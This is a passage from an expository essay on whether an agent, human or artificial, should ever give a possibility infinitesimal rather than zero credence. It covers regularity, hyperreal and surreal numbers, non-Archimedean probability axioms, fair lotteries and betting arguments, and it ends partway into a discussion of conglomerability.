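# Should an artificial agent ever give a possibility infinitesimal rather than zero credence?

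## Credence, zero, and the demand that every possibility gets some probability

A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1. An agent that is 80 percent confident of rain has credence 0.8 in rain. Bayesian epistemology is the theory of how credences should fit together and how evidence should change them. In ordinary Bayesian learning, evidence can raise a credence of 0.001 but never a credence of 0. Many philosophers have therefore concluded that a rational agent should give credence 0 only to what it is certain cannot happen. Some situations, however, contain too many possibilities for each to receive a positive real number as its credence. Since about 1980, the most popular solution has been to allow infinitesimal credences, which are positive but smaller than 1/n for every natural number n. Whether an agent, human or artificial, should ever hold such a credence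 instead of 0 depends largely on what it would change in the agent's learning and choices.

### The Bayesian tools

An agent's credences concern a set of possibilities, exactly one of which is actual. One roll of a die has six possibilities. A proposition corresponds to the set of possibilities in which it is true, so "the roll is even" is the set {2, 4, 6}. Credences obey three axioms: no credence is negative, the whole set has credence 1, and the credence that either of two incompatible propositions is true equals the sum of their credences. An agent that takes the die to be fair therefore has credence 1/6 in each number and 1/2 in "the roll is even".

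A conditional credence P(A | B) is the agent's credence in A on the supposition that B is true. The ratio formula fixes it as

P(A | B) = P(A ∩ B) / P(B), provided P(B) > 0,

where A ∩ B is the proposition that both are true. For the die, the credence in a six given an even roll is (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3. The proviso matters, since without it the formula would call for division by zero. The philosopher Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, starts instead from the multiplied form, P(A | B) × P(B) = P(A ∩ B). It agrees with the ratio wherever the ratio exists, and it leaves room for conditional credences given something of credence 0.

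Conditionalization is the standard rule for learning. When an agent learns B and nothing more, it replaces its credence in each A with its old P(A | B). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* divides this into two steps. The agent first sets its credence in every possibility incompatible with the evidence to 0, then scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. For example, an agent that learns a fair die landed even lowers its credence in 1, 3 and 5 to 0 and raises its credence in 2, 4 and 6 from 1/6 to 1/3 each.

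Credences guide action through expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence in that outcome. The standard advice is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. If utility goes by dollars, a ticket that costs $1 and pays $12 if the die lands six is worth 12 × 1/6 − 1 = $1 to the agent before it learns anything about the roll, and 12 × 1/3 − 1 = $3 once it knows the roll was even.

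### What regularity requires

Regularity is the rule that a rational agent gives credence 0 only to what it is certain is impossible. Easwaran states it in terms of the agent's doxastic possibilities, which are the ways things could be that the agent has not ruled out with certainty. The agent gives credence 0 only to propositions true in none of these possibilities or, equivalently, credence 1 only to propositions true in all of them. The converse, that any proposition true in none of them gets credence 0, already follows from the additivity of probability. Such a proposition corresponds to the empty set ∅, which overlaps with nothing, so P(A) = P(A ∪ ∅) = P(A) + P(∅), and P(∅) must be 0.

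Many authors make the stronger demand that every logically consistent proposition get positive credence, whatever the agent has already learned. This conflicts with conditionalization. After learning that the roll was even, an agent that conditionalizes gives credence 0 to "odd", which is still logically consistent. Easwaran's version allows this, because "odd" is no longer among the agent's possibilities. Defenders of the stronger demand can adopt Jeffrey conditionalization, a more general rule under which evidence may make a proposition more likely without making it certain.

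They face other awkward cases, though. Tang's *Regularity Reformulated* points out that it seems reasonable for an agent to be certain that it exists, or that it is having an experience of blackness when it is having one, although neither proposition is a logical truth. The paper also sorts the literature by the kind of possibility each author had in mind. Abner Shimony, John Kemeny and Rudolf Carnap meant logical possibility; David Lewis apparently meant metaphysical possibility (truth in some possible world); Robert Stalnaker meant compatibility with what the agent knows; and Alan Hájek meant doxastic possibility.

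Another worry is computational. An agent that gives positive credence to every coherent hypothesis, including that it is a brain in a vat, must keep a vast number of credences consistent with one another. Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, argues that only an ideally rational, logically omniscient agent could do this. He cites George Cooper's 1990 proof that exact Bayesian inference is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. The objection doesn't depend on infinity, and it applies to any machine with limited computing power.

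The weaker version avoids these problems but rules out less. If "doxastically possible" meant "compatible with what the agent believes", an agent could be regular and still give credence 1 to every ordinary belief it held. Tang's example is the belief that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE, which hardly anyone should hold with full certainty. Easwaran avoids this by defining the possibilities in terms of what the agent is certain of, since an agent can believe something without being certain of it. But his rule doesn't limit what an agent may be certain of, and he treats any such limit as a separate principle. Hájek, in *Staying Regular?*, says an agent can violate regularity either by giving credence 0 to a possibility it recognizes or by having no credence in it at all. Leaving a possibility out of the agent's set altogether doesn't violate regularity, so a program can be regular and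 still be unable to find the truth because its designers left the true hypothesis off its list.

### From strict coherence to infinitesimals

The rule entered the literature in 1955 through Shimony's work on betting. He called a set of betting rates incoherent if some series of bets at those rates could give the agent a net loss but never a net gain. He called the absence of this defect *coherence*, Kemeny called it *strict fairness*, and by the time of *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968) the usual name was *strict coherence*. In 1950 Carnap had already used "regular" for functions that give a positive value to every complete description of a finite world. According to Wenmackers, in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, the results of Shimony, Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman together show that, for a finite number of possibilities, credences are strictly coherent if and only if they are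 regular.

Shimony saw that infinite sets would be harder. He wrote that the right betting rate there would be an "infinitesimal", which the real numbers do not include. Carnap followed up this suggestion in notes written in 1960, looking for credences in a richer number system. The notes were published only in 1980, with a comment by D. Hoover that some of the proposed axioms contradicted the others. By then Abraham Robinson had given a rigorous account of infinitesimals, and in 1969 Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg had used his hyperreal numbers to measure the chance that a dart hits a given point. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), Lewis required every reasonable initial credence function to be regular. He answered the objection that there are too many possible worlds by allowing infinitesimal values. Brian Skyrms made the same proposal that year. Easwaran notes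 that Lewis spent two quick paragraphs on the matter and Skyrms a brief appendix, and that philosophers in the area largely accepted the solution for decades.

Statisticians call the stronger demand Cromwell's rule. Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley advised reserving probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that logic alone settles, and giving even the hypothesis that the moon is made of green cheese a probability of about one in a million. To see why, suppose a stranger picks one of three coins, two fair and one with heads on both sides, and tosses three heads in a row. An observer whose credence in the two-headed coin started at 1/3 should now have credence 4/5, but if it had started at 0, it would stay there even after a thousand heads.

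### Where real numbers suffice and where they fail

An agent can give every possibility a positive credence using only ordinary real numbers, as long as there are at most countably many possibilities. If there are finitely many, it can give each an equal share. If there are infinitely many but they can be listed as first, second, third and so on, it can give the first 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on. In both cases the weights sum to 1, and every proposition true in at least one possibility gets at least that possibility's weight, so the agent is regular.

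Real numbers cannot give positive credence to every one of uncountably many mutually exclusive possibilities, which are too many to list. At most n exclusive propositions can have credence 1/n or more, because the credences of n + 1 such propositions would sum to at least (n + 1)/n, which is more than 1. For example, at most two can have credence 1/2 or more. Every positive real number is at least 1/n for some n, so we can list all the exclusive propositions with positive credence by starting with those with credence at least 1, then adding any new ones with at least 1/2, then any new ones with at least 1/3, and so on. Each stage adds finitely many, so only countably many exclusive possibilities can have positive real credence. If there are uncountably many, nearly all of them get 0 or no credence at all. In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek proves a similar theorem, that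 uncountably many genuine possibilities must have credence zero, an infinitesimal credence, a vague one or none.

Even the most ordinary statistical prior violates the demand that every possibility get some probability. Suppose an agent spreads its credence evenly over the possible biases of a coin, so that its credence that the bias lies between a and b is b − a. Its credence that the coin is exactly fair is then 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, though nothing in its evidence rules this out. The agent could assign some credence, say 1/2, to exact fairness and spread the rest, but uncountably many other biases would still have credence 0.

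Even when the set of possibilities is only countably infinite, an agent that must treat them all alike cannot give each one a positive real credence. Suppose a fair lottery has one ticket for each natural number, and exactly one ticket wins. Fairness gives every ticket the same credence k. If k is a positive real number, some finite number m of tickets has total credence mk > 1, which the axioms forbid, so k = 0. The weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on would be regular but not fair, since ticket 1 would win half the time and ticket 20 less than once in a million draws.

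Giving every ticket zero credence also creates a problem, because the zeros add up to 0 while the credence that some ticket wins is 1. An agent with these credences must give up countable additivity, the principle that the credence in a countable union of exclusive propositions is the sum of their credences. Bruno de Finetti, who devised the example, accepted this. Andrei Kolmogorov's standard axioms for probability include the principle, so they cannot represent this lottery.

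### The dart and the endless run of heads

Two examples recur throughout the literature. In Easwaran's version of the first, someone throws a dart at a board, and the agent's credence that the center of its tip lands in any region is proportional to the region's area. Suppose the board is square and a vertical line cuts it in half. For any positive whole number n, the line lies inside a vertical strip 1/(n + 1) as wide as the board. The agent's credence that the dart lands in the strip is 1/(n + 1), so its credence that the dart lands exactly on the line is at most 1/(n + 1), which is less than 1/n. Its credence for any single point on the line is no higher than its credence for the line.

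The second example is a fair coin tossed once a second forever. Every toss lands heads only if the first n do, and the credence in that is 1/2ⁿ. The credence in endless heads is therefore at most 1/2ⁿ, which is less than 1/n, for every n. The same reasoning applies to every other fully specified sequence of heads and tails, yet, as Skyrms noted, one of these sequences has to occur.

Easwaran calls a proposition minuscule if its credence is smaller than 1/n for every natural number n, a term he chose to cover both zero and infinitesimal credence. Both proofs use only the axioms and the order of the numbers, so they show that the credence is zero or infinitesimal but not which. Among the real numbers the only minuscule credence is 0, so giving a minuscule possibility a real-valued credence violates regularity.

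One way out is to deny that such cases are possible. Greco mentions strict finitists, who distrust arguments from infinity. Bottazzi and Katz (2025), in *History of Archimedean and Non-Archimedean Approaches to Uniform Processes*, make the subtler point that an infinite sequence of tosses is a mathematical model of a vast number of tosses, and that other models of the same process are available. Easwaran gives a less exotic case, the exact value of a physical constant. Measurement leaves a range of values open. For every n, an agent can divide that range into n intervals it finds equally likely, so its credence in any exact value is at most 1/n. Space and time may be discrete in some way that undermines the example, but an agent that is not certain of this still has the exact values among its possibilities, so the problem seems to remain.

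### Zero, tiny and infinitesimal credences

A credence of 0, a tiny real credence such as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and an infinitesimal credence are all negligible in daily life, but they behave quite differently. Suppose an agent gives a credence of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to the hypothesis that a coin has heads on both sides and the rest to its being fair. Each head doubles the odds in favor of the two-headed coin, and after 333 heads in a row the agent thinks it more likely than not. An infinitesimal credence would stay infinitesimal after any finite number of heads, and a credence of 0 would stay 0.

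Tiny real, infinitesimal and zero credences can also lead to different choices. A prize worth 10¹⁰³ units of utility, at credence 10⁻¹⁰⁰, adds 1,000 units to an act's expected utility and can easily decide what the agent does. At an infinitesimal credence, the same prize adds less than any positive real amount, so it cannot outweigh a cost of one cent. It can still break a tie between otherwise equal acts, which it cannot do at credence 0.

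Lewis later said that people who think zero-chance events sometimes happen are making a rounding error, because they mistake an infinitesimal chance for zero. Rounding infinitesimals to zero also loses comparisons between events. Bernstein and Wattenberg claimed that on their account, a dart thrown at the interval from 0 to 1 is exactly half as likely to hit a rational number below 1/4 as one below 1/2, although standard measure theory gives both events probability 0. Wenmackers credits Hájek with the reply that 0 is also exactly half of 0. But with infinitesimals, the first probability is also smaller than the second.

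## What an infinitesimal probability is

An infinitesimal can serve as a credence only if an agent can add it, multiply it, divide by it and compare it with other credences. Robinson's hyperreal numbers allow all of this and are still the usual choice for infinitesimal probabilities. The most concrete way to build them starts from infinite sequences of real numbers.

### Building the hyperreals from sequences

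Mathematicians often build the real numbers from sequences of fractions, so that 3, 3.1, 3.14, 3.141, … stands for π. The hyperreals come from sequences of real numbers in much the same way, except that every sequence stands for a number, even one like 1, 2, 3, … that grows without limit. An ordinary real number such as 5 becomes the constant sequence 5, 5, 5, …. Addition and multiplication work position by position.

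This recipe alone does not give a usable number system. Wenmackers (2012), in *Hyperreals and Their Applications*, multiplies 0, 1, 1, 1, … by 1, 0, 0, 0, … and gets 0, 0, 0, …. Neither factor is zero but the product is, which makes division impossible. The cure is to ignore differences at too few positions. Two sequences count as the same number if they agree at a "large" set of positions, and the rule for which sets are large is an ultrafilter. It must satisfy five conditions:

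- The empty set is not large.
- Any set that contains a large set is large.
- The positions that two large sets have in common form a large set.
- For every set of positions, either it or its complement is large.
- No single position is large on its own.

An ultrafilter that meets the last condition is called free. Alexander and Pedersen (2024), in *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, compare the large sets to majorities in an election where every natural number has a vote. The fourth condition guarantees a winner, and the fifth rules out a dictator. The third is an odd rule for majorities, but it is necessary for equality because if x and y agree at a large set of positions, and so do y and z, then x and z must also agree at a large set.

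Together the conditions make every finite set small. Each single position is small, so its complement is large, and the overlap of finitely many such complements is also large. Changing finitely many terms of a sequence therefore never changes the number it represents. In Wenmackers's example, 0, 1, 1, 1, … is 1, and 1, 0, 0, 0, … is 0. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … is 1 under some ultrafilters and 0 under others, because the conditions require either the even or the odd positions to form a large set but don't settle which.

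One hyperreal is less than another if its terms are smaller at a large set of positions. For any two sequences, each position belongs to one of three sets, depending on whether the first sequence's term is smaller than, equal to or greater than the second's. Exactly one of these sets is large, so any two hyperreals can be compared.

Let ω be the number represented by the sequence 1, 2, 3, …. The sequence exceeds a million at all but the first million positions, so ω is greater than a million. By the same reasoning, ω is greater than every real number. Its reciprocal, 1/ω, is represented by the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, …. Every term is positive, and every term after the nth is below 1/n, so 1/ω is an infinitesimal. Other infinitesimals include 2/ω, which is twice as large as 1/ω, 1/ω², which is infinitely smaller, and 1/√ω, which is infinitely larger. There is no smallest or largest positive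 infinitesimal, since halving or doubling one gives another.

### Standard part and transfer

Two hyperreals are infinitely close if they are equal or differ by an infinitesimal. Every finite hyperreal x is infinitely close to exactly one real number, its standard part, written st(x). The standard part is the least upper bound of the real numbers below x. For example, st(1/2 − 1/(2ω)) = 1/2 and st(1/ω) = 0, but ω is infinite, so it has no standard part. If an agent replaces all its credences with their standard parts, the new credences are real and still obey the basic axioms, but every infinitesimal credence becomes 0.

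The transfer principle is that every first-order statement true of the real numbers is also true of the hyperreals. A first-order statement can be about every number or some number, but not about every set of numbers. "Every number except 0 has a reciprocal" is first-order, so an agent can divide by an infinitesimal credence and use the ratio formula as usual.

Transfer also extends the sets and functions that a statement mentions. For example, every positive real number exceeds 1/n for some natural number n. In the transferred statement, n ranges over the hypernatural numbers, which include infinite whole numbers such as ω + 1. The statement therefore holds for 1/ω, which exceeds 1/(ω + 1) even though it is smaller than 1/n for every ordinary natural number n.

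Statements that hold for all sets of real numbers can fail once infinitesimals are included. Every non-empty set of reals with an upper bound has a least upper bound, but Wenmackers points out that the set of infinitesimals has none. Suppose b were its least upper bound. If b is infinitesimal, then 2b is a larger infinitesimal, so b is not an upper bound. If b is not infinitesimal, then b/2 is a smaller upper bound. This matters for probability because Kolmogorov's rule for infinite unions relies on least upper bounds.

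### The axioms of Non-Archimedean Probability

In *Non-Archimedean Probability*, Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018) propose five axioms to replace Kolmogorov's. Let Ω be the set of all possibilities, and let A and B be any subsets of Ω.

- NAP0, domain and range: P gives every subset of Ω a value in some ordered field that contains the real numbers. (An ordered field is a number system with the usual arithmetic and order.)
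- NAP1, positivity: P(A) ≥ 0.
- NAP2, normalization: P(A) = 1 if and only if A = Ω.
- NAP3, additivity: if A ∩ B = ∅, then P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B).
- NAP4, non-Archimedean continuity: P(A | λ) is a real number for every finite non-empty set λ of possibilities, and P(A) = J(φ), where φ(λ) = P(A | λ) and J is a map that preserves sums and products.

NAP2 makes regularity an axiom. If P(A) = 0, the complement of A has probability 1, so it must be the whole of Ω, and A must be empty. The ratio formula therefore works for every B except the empty set. NAP0 also gives every subset of Ω a probability, whereas Kolmogorov's version must leave some sets without one in many infinite cases.

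NAP4 starts from the probability of A given that the truth lies in some finite set λ. This probability is an ordinary real number. Repeating this for ever larger finite sets yields a family of real numbers, and J turns the family into one number, P(A), much as the ultrafilter turns a sequence into a hyperreal. Benci and colleagues prove that Kolmogorov's continuity axiom is equivalent to a similar principle, in which P(A) is the ordinary limit of A's probabilities given larger and larger sets. So the two theories differ mainly in the kind of limit they take.

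NAP4 also prevents any single possibility from being infinitely less likely than another. For any two single possibilities a and b, the probability of a given "a or b" must be a real number, and by NAP2 it lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the probability of a is a real multiple of the probability of b. If Ω is finite, every probability is real. An agent that wants to give one of just two possibilities a credence of 1/ω needs looser rules, such as those in the game-theory paper *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle* (2025), which allows hyperreal probabilities on finite sets. Under the NAP axioms, the agent could instead divide the other possibility into infinitely many equally likely ones.

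The two theories add up infinitely many probabilities differently. Kolmogorov's countable additivity says that for exclusive events A₁, A₂, and so on,

P(A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ …) = lim [P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ)] as n grows.

If each event has probability 1/ω, the running totals are 1/ω, 2/ω, 3/ω and so on. They have no least upper bound and no limit, so the rule gives no answer. The NAP rule is

P(⋃ Aⱼ) = J(σ), where σ(λ) = Σ P(Aⱼ | λ).

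For each finite set λ, the rule adds up the events' probabilities given λ, of which only finitely many differ from 0. It then applies J to these sums, σ(λ). The rule works for any number of exclusive events, even uncountably many. But it adds no further constraint on P, because σ(λ) equals P(⋃ Aⱼ | λ) by finite additivity, and the rule then follows from the way NAP4 defines P.

### A fair lottery over the natural numbers

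Benci and colleagues apply the axioms to de Finetti's fair lottery. To find the probability that the winning number is in a set A, they take the finite sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, and calculate what fraction of each belongs to A. The probability is the hyperreal number that this sequence of fractions represents.

For ticket 3 the fractions are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, …, which agree with 1/ω from the third position on. Ticket 3 therefore has probability 1/ω, and so does every other ticket. Any 1,000 tickets together have probability 1000/ω, which is still infinitesimal. The conditional probability that ticket 7 wins, given that ticket 7 or ticket 12 wins, is (1/ω) / (2/ω) = 1/2, as expected.

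The fractions for the even tickets are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, and so on. They equal 1/2 at every even position n and 1/2 − 1/(2n) at every odd one. The even tickets therefore have probability exactly 1/2 if the even positions are a large set, which means that ω is even, and 1/2 − 1/(2ω) if ω is odd. Benci and colleagues show that using only some of the finite sets gives neater answers. If only sets of the form {1, …, m!} are used, the multiples of k have probability exactly 1/k for every k.

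No choice of ultrafilter can make every set's probability equal its long-run frequency, though. Removing ticket 2 from the even tickets leaves their long-run frequency at 1/2 but lowers their probability by 1/ω. Wenmackers notes that for some sets without a long-run frequency, the probability can be anything from an infinitesimal to just short of 1, depending on the ultrafilter. Critics hold this dependence against infinitesimal credences.

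The lottery also shows that an agent cannot work out the sum of infinitely many infinitesimal probabilities from the probabilities alone, because the sum depends on which tickets they belong to. The even-numbered tickets and the square-numbered tickets can each be listed as first, second, third and so on, with probability 1/ω for each ticket. But the even tickets total about 1/2, while the squares total about 1/√ω, which is infinitesimal.

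### An endless run of heads

Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, extends the probability of n heads in a row, 1/2ⁿ, to position ω. If the tosses are numbered 1, 2, 3, …, the probability that all land heads is the hyperreal

1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … = 1/2^ω,

and the probability of tails at some point is 1 − 1/2^ω. The number 1/2^ω is infinitely smaller than 1/ω, and also than 1/ω², 1/ω³ and every other such power. Endless heads or endless tails together have probability 2/2^ω, and a fair die that lands six forever has 1/6^ω. Leaving out the first toss doubles the probability that all the rest land heads.

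Benci and colleagues get an infinitesimal another way, by treating every complete sequence of heads and tails as equally likely. Each sequence then has probability 1/N, where N is the infinite number of sequences as their theory counts them. They choose J so that any particular results on n tosses still have probability exactly 1/2ⁿ. 1/N need not equal Ord's 1/2^ω. Both theories make endless heads possible and infinitesimally likely, but neither the coin nor the basic axioms determine a single value.

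Alexander and Pedersen apply the same idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries to maximize a total reward. Their agents live forever in a garden with one forbidden action. An agent's total reward is 1 if it never takes that action and 0 otherwise. Agent A takes it with probability 0.0001% on each turn, and agent B with probability 99.999%. After n turns, A has avoided it with probability 0.999999ⁿ and B with probability 0.00001ⁿ. Both probabilities approach 0 as n grows, so in real numbers both agents have an expected total reward of 0. In hyperreals, A's expected total reward is 0.999999^ω and B's is 0.00001^ω, which is smaller.

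The paper concludes that real numbers may be too coarse to measure the intelligence of such agents. But A is ahead after every finite number of turns, so comparing the agents turn by turn would also rank A first, without infinitesimals. Ord similarly concedes that his own method ranks infinite streams of value just as an existing overtaking rule does, unless one commits to a particular ultrafilter. He thinks the advantage of his method is that it gives actual numbers to use in further calculations.

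### What is lost

The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … converges to 0 in the real numbers because its terms eventually fall below any given positive number. In the hyperreals, the terms never fall below the infinitesimal 1/ω, so the sequence does not converge to 0. *Short introduction to Nonstandard Analysis* makes the same point using the intervals from 0 to 1/n, excluding the endpoints. No real number lies in all of these intervals, but every positive infinitesimal does.

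A sequence of hyperreals indexed by the natural numbers converges only if it eventually stops changing. This is because for any list e₁, e₂, e₃, … of positive hyperreals, there is a positive hyperreal d smaller than every member. We can write each member as a sequence of positive reals and define the nth term of d as half the smallest of the nth terms of e₁ to eₙ. From position k on, each term of d is smaller than the corresponding term of eₖ, so d is smaller than eₖ. If a sequence has infinitely many terms that differ from some number L, we can take their distances from L as the list. Each of those terms is then more than d away from L, so the sequence does not converge to L.

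An agent whose credence in a hypothesis runs 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on therefore never converges to 1 in the hyperreals, although its credence eventually exceeds every real number below 1. *The Way of the Infinitesimal* (2017) describes the usual fix. A sequence of reals converges to L in the ordinary sense exactly when its terms at all infinite positions are infinitely close to L, so ordinary results about limits still hold for real-valued sequences, but not as results about limits in the hyperreals.

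The other loss is that nobody can write down a free ultrafilter. The proof that one exists uses a form of the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many selections at once without a rule for making them. Curt Schmieden and Detlef Laugwitz avoided free ultrafilters in 1958 by counting a set as large only if it leaves out finitely many positions. As Wenmackers explains, the set of even numbers is then neither large nor small, so the event that an even ticket wins has no probability.

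Infinitesimals as such do not require the axiom of choice. Hrbacek and Katz (2020), in *Infinitesimal analysis without the Axiom of Choice*, add the word "standard" to the language of set theory, with axioms for its use. In their theory, SPOT, infinitesimals are positive real numbers smaller than every standard positive real. Set theory without choice can already prove every theorem of SPOT stated in the ordinary language of sets, so SPOT cannot prove that a free ultrafilter exists, as *Effective infinitesimals in R* (2023) notes. The NAP axioms do require a free ultrafilter, since Benci and colleagues show that on any infinite Ω the map J determines an ultrafilter.

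Designers therefore cannot explicitly specify a complete NAP credence function for an agent. The agent could still follow Ord's approach and treat a claim as settled only if the claim holds for every ultrafilter. In the lottery set up above, it would accept that a set of 1,000 tickets has probability 1000/ω and leave open whether the set of even tickets has probability exactly 1/2.

### A smaller number system and a larger one

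An agent that needs only one infinitesimal ε and the numbers that arithmetic can build from it and the reals can use a much smaller system. The smallest ordered field that contains the reals and ε consists of fractions of polynomials in ε, such as (1 + 3ε) / (2 − ε²). A computer can store each fraction as two short lists of coefficients, provided it can store the coefficients. With ε = 1/ω, the system includes 1000/ω and 1/2 − 1/(2ω). It doesn't include 1/2^ω or a square root of ε, and the lack of a square root means that full transfer fails.

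The small system recovers some limits. Every positive number in it exceeds some power of ε, so the sequence ε, ε², ε³, … converges to 0. *Naïve Infinitesimal Analysis* (2020) finds the same behavior in a related system built on one infinitesimal. In the hyperreals, by contrast, 1/ω, 1/ω², 1/ω³, … does not converge to 0, because its terms stay above 1/2^ω. But even in the small system, 1, 1/2, 1/3, … does not converge to 0, because its terms stay above ε.

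The surreal numbers, which John Conway invented, form a far larger system. Each surreal number is built from two sets of earlier ones, where everything in the first set is less than everything in the second. The new number is the simplest one between them. Two empty sets give 0. The set {0, 1, 2, …} with nothing above it gives ω, and {0} with {1, 1/2, 1/4, …} above it gives 1/ω. The construction needs no ultrafilter. It also gives ω a special place among the infinite numbers. Ord sees this as a possible advantage, because he has no principled reason to choose the hyperreal ω over other infinite hyperreals as a unit.

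*Commuting and noncommuting infinitesimals* (2013) reports a theorem by Philip Ehrlich that the surreals have the same arithmetic and order as a maximal hyperreal field. However, probability theory for the surreals is much less developed. Bottazzi and Katz write that non-Archimedean systems other than the hyperreals are not yet powerful enough to model regular chances, though they mention a recent approach that uses a system in which some numbers cannot be compared.

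## Bets that expose zero credences and infinitesimal ones

An agent's credences determine which bets it considers worth taking, so a credence that leads to a foolish bet looks like a mistake. Philosophers have applied this test to both zero and infinitesimal credences. An agent with credence 0 in a possibility seems willing to take a bet that it might lose and cannot win. An agent with equal infinitesimal credences in infinitely many possibilities can make two trades that together guarantee it loses money, even though it considers each one a bargain at the time.

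### A ticket sold for nothing

A $1 bet on A pays its holder $1 if A is true and nothing otherwise. Shimony and Kemeny's betting argument for regularity uses such bets. Stalnaker gave a version of it in 1970 and Skyrms another in 1980. Easwaran reconstructs it from three premises:

1. A rational agent regards a bet as fair, whether it buys or sells, if the price equals its credence times the stake. It regards any lower price as favorable to buy at and any higher price as favorable to sell at.
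2. A rational agent never regards a bet as fair or favorable if it might lose and cannot gain.
3. An agent that sells a bet on A for $0 loses if A is true and cannot gain.

Suppose an agent has credence 0 in endless heads but isn't certain that the coin will ever land tails. By the first premise, its fair price for a $1 bet on endless heads is 0 × $1 = $0, so it regards giving the bet away as a fair trade. By the third premise, it could lose a dollar on that trade and can't gain anything. The second premise rules this out, so a rational agent cannot have credence 0 in something it considers possible.

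The argument resembles the Dutch book argument for the probability axioms. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent considers individually fair or favorable but that together guarantee it a loss. For example, an agent with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain will pay $0.60 for a bet that returns $1 if it rains, and another $0.60 for a bet that returns $1 if it doesn't. It spends $1.20 and gets back $1 either way.

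The agent that gives away the bet on endless heads is not guaranteed to lose, and will almost certainly break even. One could therefore reply that only a sure loss shows irrationality. Easwaran finds this hard to accept, because it would let a rational agent risk a loss with no possible gain. He rejects the first premise instead.

### Breaking ties by dominance

Easwaran's weaker premise covers only favorable bets. An agent should be willing to buy a bet for less than its credence times the stake and to sell it for more, and it should regard a combination of favorable bets as favorable. The premise leaves open what the agent should do when the price equals its credence times the stake. An agent with credence 0 in endless heads should therefore be willing to sell the bet for a cent, but the premise neither requires nor forbids selling it for $0. The argument can now prove only that no rational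 agent has a credence below 0, which the axioms already require.

The ordinary Dutch book argument works even with the change. The agent in the rain example will pay $0.59 for each bet, which is less than its credence times the stake, and it still loses $0.18. Whenever a finite set of fair bets guarantees the agent a loss, the other party can give up a small part of the profit to make every bet favorable by the agent's credences.

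At the exact price, Easwaran breaks the tie by comparing the outcomes in each possibility. The seller of the bet on endless heads might lose and can't win, and the reverse is true for the buyer. So when two acts have equal expected utility, an agent could follow a dominance rule and choose the one that does at least as well in every possibility and better in some. It would then refuse to give the bet away but would accept it as a gift. Easwaran adds that decision theory already needs more than a comparison of expected utilities when these are infinite or undefined.

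If prices must be real numbers, a bet on an event with infinitesimal credence has no exactly fair price. Suppose an agent has infinitesimal credence that a coin will land heads forever. For a bet that pays $1 if it does, every positive real price is too high and $0 is too low. The fair price would be an infinitesimal fraction of a dollar, so a defender of regularity who holds that every bet has an exactly fair price would have to allow infinitesimal prices.

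Infinitesimals don't help with a more dramatic case from Timothy Williamson either. An agent with credence 1 in a proposition should apparently accept a penny in exchange for agreeing to be tortured if the proposition is false. Easwaran objects that this proves too much, since an agent with credence very slightly below 1 should also take the penny. If torture has a finite disutility, this includes any agent whose credence is only infinitesimally below 1.

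The dominance rule fully protects a real-valued agent from the kind of loss in the betting argument, where the agent holds a set of bets that can lose but not win. Suppose the agent accepts a finite set of bets, each of which either has positive expected utility or has expected utility 0 and dominates doing nothing. If any of the bets has positive expected utility, the whole set does too, which means it can win. If they all have expected utility 0, each can win and none can lose, so the set can win and cannot lose.

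The dominance rule also helps when a gain is certain but has no positive real expected value. Suppose a fair lottery over the natural numbers pays 1/n dollars if ticket n wins. The prize is always positive, but only the first 100 tickets pay a cent or more, and together they have credence 0. For any other positive amount, only finitely many tickets pay that much, so the expected prize is 0. This violates a condition that Pruss (2022) considers plausible in *Dominance and countably infinite fair lotteries*, that a wager which pays less than another on every ticket should have a lower expected value. In the hyperreals, the expected prize is a positive infinitesimal, represented by the sequence whose nth term is the average prize of the first n tickets. An agent with real-valued credences who follows the dominance rule would also accept the free prize.

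Not everyone thinks an agent must accept a bet that might win and can't lose. Pruss (2022) considers valuing a game at zero if it never pays a negative amount and is nearly certain to pay less than any given positive amount. Someone who turned the game down would lose something, but probably very little.

Dominance gives no ranking, however, when a bet wins in one zero-credence possibility and loses in another. Suppose a bet pays $2 if a dart hits point a and costs $1 if it hits point b. If an agent has zero credence that the dart will hit either point, the bet has expected utility 0, and neither accepting nor declining dominates. If the agent instead has the same infinitesimal credence ε in each hit, the bet has expected utility 2ε − ε = ε, which is positive, so the agent accepts.

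An agent that treats all such unbroken ties as fair still has the original problem. It might accept a bet that wins $1 on a and loses $2 on b, then another that wins $1 on b and loses $2 on a. Together they lose $1 on either point and never win. The agent could avoid this by declining every tied bet that doesn't dominate doing nothing, but it would then also decline a bet that pays $2 on a and costs $1 on b. Equal infinitesimal credences give sensible answers in all these cases, as would a conditional credence of 1/2 in each point, given that the dart hits one of them. The dominance rule alone is enough to answer the betting argument, but it can't guide every choice that infinitesimals can.

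### Two fair draws and a certain loss

The betting argument against infinitesimals concerns conglomerability. A partition is a set of mutually exclusive propositions, one of which must be true. An agent's credences are conglomerable over a partition if, for any proposition A, whenever its conditional credences in A given each member of the partition all lie within some bounds, its overall credence in A does too. For example, if its credence in sunshine tomorrow is between 0.7 and 0.8 both given that tomorrow is cold and given that it isn't, its overall credence in sunshine should also be between 0.7 and 0.8. Conglomerability always holds for finite partitions, because the overall credence is a weighted average of the conditional ones.

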